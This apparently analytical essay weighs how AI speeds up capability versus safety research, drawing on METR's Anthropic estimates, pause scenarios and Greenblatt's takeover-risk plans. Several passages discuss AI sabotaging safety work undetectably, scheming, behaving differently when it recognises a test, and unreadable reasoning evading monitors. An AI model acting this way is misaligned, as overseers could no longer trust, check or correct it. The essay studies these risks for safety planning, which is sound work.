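In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined what the eightfold increase could mean for research. Kwa notes that faster coding can raise even code output only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. If engineers used to spend half their time on other work, and each project still needs the same amount, instant coding could only double their output. For instant coding to raise output eightfold, they would have to have spent at least seven-eighths of their time coding before.

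Engineers now probably produce code that nobody would have written before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic gives it as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so the fixes didn't bring the next model four years closer.

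Studies outside the AI companies also find that gains shrink on the way to a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that someone must still review and may reject.

Human code review also became a bottleneck at Anthropic as engineers produced more code. An automated reviewer now checks every change, but in a test on past incidents on Claude's website, it would have caught only about a third of the bugs that caused them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents that employees worked with interactively ran for six hours for every hour of employee time. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their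 working week to read everything their agents produced. Many employees now build tools to keep track of agents instead.

Employees' estimates are much higher than any measure of finished research. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. In informal polls and interviews later that year, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

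Such estimates are poor evidence. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, criticised a similar survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and pointed out that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

### An outside estimate for capability research

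METR has since made the first detailed outside estimate of how fast a frontier company is improving its models. Its staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, using unreleased models' scores and about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

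The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when every developer's models are included. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

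METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. That guess allows a rough estimate of c. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, other causes alone would have made progress 1.2 times as fast, so AI multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if progress was only 1.3 times as fast, and about 2.1 if it was 3 times as fast.

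This value is relative to a period when researchers already used some AI, so c would be higher if measured against no AI. Other problems may make the value too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

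The public also cannot check a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

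Anthropic's earlier public statements were more cautious. In its August risk report, the company said the speedup from AI had "not yet" reached a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and described a higher value as plausible. METR used the figures in that version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card's estimate was a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

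These findings are less contradictory than they seem, because progress can double without AI having doubled it. METR's figures imply that AI contributed a factor of about 1.7. The difference matters for Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

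### Which kind of research gains more

METR's estimate is a rough but independent measure of how much AI speeds up capability research at one company. No comparable estimate appears to exist for safety research, so nobody can yet say whether m is larger than c. A benchmark index could not fill this gap, because there is no agreed score for how well researchers understand a model's aims.

The main reason to expect safety research to lag is still that many of its results are hard to check, whereas METR measured gains on well-specified tasks. Work that can't be scored needs careful human readers, and human attention is already scarce. For example, Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents flags roughly 100,000 transcripts each week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious.

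Capability research has most of the agents and computing power, and commercial incentives favour it too. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot assume safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, on the blog astrangeattractor, treats whether safety will keep pace as an open question.

AI may instead speed up safety research more than capability research, because it adds research labour but not chips. If capability research depends more on large training runs, a shortage of chips will hold it back more, while safety researchers can use the extra labour for monitoring tools, test cases and smaller experiments. Suppose waiting for computing power takes up half of the time in capability research and a quarter in safety research, and AI makes everything else five times faster. Capability research then goes 1.7 times as fast and safety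 research 2.5 times. The higher share of safety work in Anthropic's AI-driven research fits this argument, though it may only mean that safety teams run fewer large training jobs.

According to The Indian Express, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in capabilities. This suggests that chips may not yet be holding capability research back enough to give safety research an advantage.

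Fortune reported that some people also hope AI able to improve itself would make a breakthrough in safety. That could raise m suddenly, but only once AI was close to the level that safety research is supposed to prepare for. At present, the difficulty of checking results seems to matter more for the hardest alignment questions, while cheap labour seems to matter more for routine testing and engineering. Averaged over both kinds of work, m could be higher or lower than c.

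### More time or less

The table applies the accounting formula to METR's figures, with c at 1.7, an optional 12-month delay, and 24 months until dangerous AI at the unassisted pace. Without the delay, dangerous AI arrives after about 14 months. The values of m are invented.

| Safety multiplier | Gain from assistance alone, in months | Gain with a 12-month delay as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, below c | −7.1 | 7.3 |
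| 1.7, equal to c | 0 | 20.4 |
| 2.2, above c | 7.1 | 33.5 |

A delay without any AI assistance would gain 12 months. In the first row, the two routes together gain less than that, because AI speeds up the development of dangerous systems more than it speeds up safety research. Safety researchers would still be worse off if they gave up AI while capability researchers kept using it. If m is 1, using AI only for capability research would take away almost ten months of useful time.

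Most published forecasts already include some acceleration from AI, so applying the formula to them directly can count the speedup twice. If a forecaster expects dangerous AI in 12 months at today's AI-assisted pace, for example, those 12 months shouldn't be divided by 1.7 again. The same progress would take about 20 months without AI, so safety research must still go 1.7 times as fast to fit 20 months of work into 12.

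The table also holds c constant, although each new model can speed up work on the next. Whether this loop sustains itself depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose the first model takes six months to build, and each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it was before. If each successor needs 1.3 times as much research as the model before it, the next two take 5.2 and 4.5 months. If each needs 1.7 times as much, they take 6.8 and 7.7 months, so progress slows even though AI keeps getting better at research.

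McCandlish said METR thinks the pace could accelerate further by default. Zvi says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people, less than a year away, but he allows that bottlenecks might appear or the estimates might be wrong. METR judged that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, so a trend fitted to that whole period is an unreliable basis for predicting a self-sustaining loop. If c keeps rising, safety research will need a rising multiplier just to avoid losing time.

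Restricting the newest model may do little to lower c. In the week after OpenAI tightened security for Astra in August, it used 59% fewer chips for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models. Researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Work on weaker models may advance the frontier less, but limiting one model is a much smaller restriction than limiting computing power.

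Companies can also raise the ratio of m to c by moving AI labour from capability research to safety. If Anthropic doubled safety's share of its AI-driven research from 12% to 24%, the share left for other work would fall only from 88% to 76%. If the pace of research in each field grows with the square root of its share, and m and c both start at 1.7, m would rise to 2.4 and c would fall to about 1.6. With 24 months left, assistance would then gain about 12 months instead of none, as much as the delay in the example. The gain would be smaller if safety teams had too few people to direct the extra agents and check their work, and rivals that kept their old shares could still build dangerous AI sooner.

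## Safety research by limited AI during a pause: one year against three

If AI does most of the safety research during a pause, the amount it finishes depends on how long the pause lasts and which models people dare to use. Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who examined Anthropic's coding figures, argued in 2025 that good management would matter much more than the pause's length. If a government ordered a pause late, when AI was already powerful, he would rather have one year led by Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, than three years led by the average head of an AI company.

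Kwa imagines a pause in which more than half of all resources go to safety and AI could make research over ten times as fast. He thinks the pace of research would then depend mainly on how capable AI can be while people can still trust it, and on how well they can understand its findings.

Managers would therefore use the most capable AI that is still trustworthy. That might mean leaving the newest model unused, as the nine-month rule would require, or building the next model and using it only for safety research. They would monitor the AI closely. Whenever the research produced a better way to prevent sabotage, they would apply it and move to a somewhat more capable model, which would speed up the search for the next safeguard. They would also have to prevent theft of the improved models, because a thief could race ahead and force the pause to end.

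Kwa expects safety research to move more than ten times faster under good management than under bad management. The gain would come partly from choosing the right level of risk, judging ambiguous evidence about whether a model is safe, and improving AI in ways that don't make it more dangerous. Making a pause ten times longer would take immense political will and diplomacy.

Good management would also be politically difficult to secure, though. A government that ordered a pause would probably leave the companies' current leaders in charge or appoint officials, and Kwa trusts governments even less than he trusts the companies. Executives would have a commercial reason to judge a more capable model safe enough to use.

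### Sixty years of research

Kwa illustrated the choice of model with invented figures for three successive AI systems. The first makes work 10 times as fast and carries an existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future) of 0.2% a year. The second makes work 20 times as fast with a risk of 1% a year, and the third makes it 40 times as fast with a risk of 5% a year.

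Suppose the world needs 60 years of safety research at today's unassisted pace. Kwa did not work through such a case, but his figures give these results:

| Speed of research | Risk per year | Years needed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.2% | 6 | 1.2% |
| 20 times | 1% | 3 | 3% |
| 40 times | 5% | 1.5 | 7.5% |

The fastest AI finishes the research four and a half years before the slowest but carries about six times the total risk. A longer pause lets people get the same research from a weaker, safer AI, so delay can reduce risk even when AI does all the work.

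This depends on risk rising faster than speed. The total risk is roughly

(research needed × yearly risk)/speed.

In Kwa's figures, each doubling of speed multiplies the yearly risk by five, so each year's worth of research carries two and a half times as much risk. If the yearly risks were instead 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.5%, the total risks would be 1.2%, 0.9% and 0.75%, and the fastest AI would be the safest choice.

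On the same figures, research during a three-year pause must go 20 times as fast, which carries a total risk of 3%. During a one-year pause, it must go 60 times as fast. Kwa gave no risk for that speed, but continuing his pattern gives about 13%, more than four times the risk of the longer pause if both are managed equally well.

Better management can make up for the shorter time. Kwa suggests that training data designed for alignment work might double an AI's research speed without making it less aligned. If good managers achieved that at every level of risk, they could finish in one year at a total risk of about 2.6%, slightly below the 3% for three years without the improvement. A speedup of just under 1.9 times would be enough to break even, far less than the tenfold difference Kwa expects. So his preference for the well-run year is reasonable on his own figures. But the extra time would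 still be valuable, because three years under the same good managers would lower the risk to 0.6%.

### When a longer pause is more dangerous

The table counts only the danger from the AI doing the research. A pause can also fail because a country breaks the agreement, a company trains a stronger model in secret, or a thief steals one. An advocate of Plan A reported that such agreements often broke down when the advocate's group tested them in war games.

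If such outside dangers add another 2% of risk a year, the totals become 13.2% for the slowest AI, 9% for the middle one and 10.5% for the fastest. The slowest is then the worst choice, because it leaves the world exposed for six years. With Kwa's figures, the slowest AI is best if the outside risk is below 0.6% a year, the middle one between 0.6% and 3%, and the fastest above that. People who expect agreements to collapse therefore have good reason to accept a more capable assistant, and better enforcement would let them use a weaker one.

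Work that AI can't speed up is a bigger problem for a short pause. Kwa's speedups have to apply to the whole project, so a fortyfold speedup is impossible if more than 2.5% of the work can't be sped up, and a tenfold one is impossible if more than 10% can't. If 5% of the 60 years of work can't be sped up, the project takes more than three years and can't be finished in a one-year pause, however good the AI or its managers are.

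### Objections and replies

One critic expected everyone to die immediately after any late pause of fixed length. On that view, a three-year pause is worth three times as much as a one-year pause because people live three times as long, and how well the pause is managed makes little difference. Kwa asked whether the critic thought alignment was too hard to solve in time, or that AI would sabotage the work in ways even very suspicious managers could not detect. The critic answered "absolutely yes" for a pause of fixed length, as opposed to one lasting until a model was aligned, and gave a less confident yes for pauses in general.

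The fixed pauses in Kwa's question may end too soon, because nobody knows how much research alignment needs. If it is equally likely to need 20, 60 or 180 years of unassisted work, and AI makes research 20 times as fast, one year would be enough in a third of cases and three years in two-thirds. In the remaining third, both pauses would end with the problem unsolved. A pause that ended only when researchers had good evidence of safety would avoid this, if governments could maintain it. Kwa thinks the world probably can't pause indefinitely, but he lists this as one of the things he might be wrong about.

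He also lists the possibility that, even after AI has automated capability research, people will still have to do safety research themselves because the results are too hard to verify. The experimental evidence is mixed. Anthropic's agents did well on alignment failures that a program could score, but Opus 4.8 wrote two clearly unpublishable papers when it had no score to improve. If people had to do even a tenth of the 60 years of work themselves, without AI speeding it up, that part would take six years at today's pace. Hiring more researchers would help only where they could work in parallel.

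Another commenter thought AI might become dangerous before it could speed up research much. The commenter wrote that the lack of danger from existing models was little evidence about a model able to double the pace of the most important alignment work. If AI does become dangerous first, a late pause would come after the danger had begun, so people would need to pause earlier and do the research with weaker assistants.

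Kwa replied that AI was improving at mathematics and software engineering faster than it was becoming misaligned or learning to sabotage work covertly. He argued that misalignment and the ability to sabotage would both have to jump suddenly for AI to be seriously dangerous by the time it doubled the pace of research. He admitted that good tests of alignment did not exist, and that companies might at any time adopt AI whose reasoning people can't read. He would change his mind if AI's research judgement stopped improving while its misbehaviour became more frequent or more serious.

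Events since then partly support him. METR's figures imply that AI already makes capability research at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, and no catastrophe has followed. In Anthropic's tests, newer models also became better at spotting mistakes in the direction of research. But the attack on Hugging Face was far more serious than the misbehaviour seen in 2025, so one of the two developments that would change his mind may have begun. The commenter's point about the hardest alignment work also remains open, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks rather than that work.

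### Greenblatt's estimates for short and long leads

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has estimated how the risk of an AI takeover depends on the time available. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts possible futures by how much governments and companies are willing to do. Plan A is an agreement like the one in *AI 2040*, which later adopted the name "Plan A".

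| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments reach a strong international agreement | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government makes a longer lead a top priority | 1–3 years | 13% |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead on safety | 2–9 months | 20% |
| D | A few dozen employees at most, in a company that mostly ignores the risk | Little | 45% |

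The largest difference is between Plans C and D, even though the leading company could have the same lead in both. Using that lead for safety lowers the risk by 25 percentage points. The longer period in Plan B lowers it by another 7, and the decade in Plan A by 6 more. So Greenblatt seems to agree with Kwa that how people use the time matters more than how much they have. A government willing to provide more time would probably also provide better security and more money, so time alone may account for even less of the improvement from C to A.

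Greenblatt's risk estimates fall much more slowly with time than the risk in the example of 60 research-years. Plan B gives roughly four times as much time as Plan C. That would cut the total risk in the example about sevenfold, but Greenblatt's estimate is only a third lower under Plan B. The example assumes that 60 years of research solves the problem and counts only the danger along the way. Greenblatt's estimates also cover the chance that the research fails or that people wrongly believe it has succeeded.

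In a 2026 response to an essay by Amodei, Greenblatt again put the risk at around 20% if Anthropic had a three-month lead. He thought two or three years spent well on safety would lower it substantially, but did not expect any company to have that long. His overall estimate was around 40%, largely because he doubted that current methods would work on AI far more capable than people, which automated AI research might produce quickly.

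He is gloomier in a draft roadmap for Plan C, written with Thomas Larsen, who argued for buying time in 2022. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of the draft, they think a takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome" even if a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months follows their advice. That is hard to reconcile with 20%. The roadmap is a set of rough notes, and all these figures are personal judgements, so their order is more informative than their size.

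### Where to spend the lead

Greenblatt and Larsen would normally pause late. They would let AI improve until it could automate both AI development and technical safety research, then spend most of the lead at that level. Like Bostrom, they want researchers to have more capable help and to study systems closer to the ones they worry about. They accept some danger in reaching that level in exchange for more time there.

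A company with a longer lead could also pause earlier, while its AI was easier to control, and still have time for a second pause. Poor security is another reason to slow down early, because a rival that depends on stolen American models and methods would slow down too.

They see little benefit in moving to an even more capable AI, because they expect human understanding to limit the pace by then, as people would have to check the AI's work before letting it continue. Suppose that in the 60-year example, checking the results takes people one extra year, during which the AI stays in use. The three systems then take 7, 4 and 2.5 years, with total risks of 1.4%, 4% and 12.5%. Moving from the middle system to the fastest saves a year and a half but roughly triples the risk.

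Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Greenblatt and Stastny, applies the same reasoning to what happens after the pause. They expect people eventually to hand over nearly all safety research and strategic decisions to AI, because people will be too slow to keep up. This would go beyond limited assistance, since people might be unable to recover if the AI turned out to be misaligned. They would therefore choose an AI only slightly more capable than the job requires, and no smarter than top human experts. Such an AI should be less likely to scheme and easier to oversee, and it might still work more than 30 times as fast as a person.

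A smarter AI might work 500 times as fast instead of 20 times, but people would need at least a few months to prepare for the handover in either case. Greenblatt and Stastny think that after a good start, the AIs would probably have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks if they had about one more month of lead. Most of the lead time is therefore needed before the handover, to find out whether the AI can be trusted.

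These tests are hard to rush. An AI may have to complete the equivalent of a several-year project, and in some fields people would need months or years to check the result. Good managers can choose better tests, but they can't always get the results sooner. Redwood Research expects the testing to be a mess if people have only a few months, and much easier if a coordinated pause or slower progress gives them a few years. Apart from arguments that depend on Kwa's invented risks, the time needed for testing is the best reason to prefer three years to one.

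The time available also determines how much AI must speed up research. One discussion of Greenblatt's argument includes a guess that building extremely powerful AI safely could take 25 to 125 years of ordinary intellectual progress. To fit that into a three-month lead over its rival, a company would need research to go 100 to 500 times as fast. With three years, it would need research to go about 8 to 42 times as fast, which is close to the range in Kwa's example.

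### Advancing the useful capabilities first

A developer could also try to make AI able to fully automate safety work sooner, relative to when it becomes more dangerous. Greenblatt and Stastny, who favor this approach, would concentrate on skills that companies might neglect, such as reasoning about confused or philosophical questions, judging uncertain evidence and making strategic decisions. If AI acquired these skills early, people could hand safety work over to a weaker system, which would have more time to do it before other dangers arrived.

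Kwa likewise sees great value in capability gains that leave safety unchanged. His example is a new design that has most of the advantages of unreadable internal reasoning but still lets people monitor the AI's reasoning.

A critic of this approach doubts that anyone can separate the two kinds of skill. Poor judgement and unreliability on questions without a known answer also hold back capability research, so fixing these weaknesses would probably speed up both kinds of research. Asking models to "think step by step" seemed a harmless way to get better answers, but it worked on many kinds of problems and helped inspire later reasoning models. Faster capability progress would leave less time for work that AI can't speed up much, such as campaigning for a pause or building the technology to verify one. Greenblatt and Stastny accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

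How much this matters depends on whether there is also a pause. The table uses the accounting introduced at the beginning and assumes that 24 months are left and that AI makes both kinds of research 1.7 times as fast. The increases are invented.

| Further increase in safety research speed | Further increase in capability research speed | Gain without a delay, in months | Gain with a 12-month delay |
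|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 20.4 |
| 50% | 20% | 6 | 36.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 30.6 |
| 20% | 50% | −4.8 | 19.7 |

As in the earlier examples, skills that help safety and capability research equally gain useful time only if there is also a delay. The critic's objection is therefore strongest while companies are still racing. A pause would be a better time to develop these skills, but its rules would have to let safety researchers improve their own AI, and inspectors would have to make sure companies did not use that permission to continue ordinary capability research.

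The critic also argues that AI's research ability is the wrong bottleneck to work on. Companies will probably make AI good at difficult research anyway, but people won't be able to use its conclusions if they can't trust it. The critic would rather work directly on alignment, for example by stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. That seems the safer choice before a pause, because it helps people trust their AI assistants and is less likely to speed up capability research.

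Greenblatt and Stastny also worry that, to do safety research without help, the AI in their proposal may need to learn new subjects from as little information as top human experts do. An AI that learned so efficiently could train on far more material than any person sees in a lifetime, and might quickly become much more capable than people. They guess that safety research doesn't require this ability, but aren't confident. If it does, developers could not build an AI that is both safely limited and able to take over the research, even with a longer pause.
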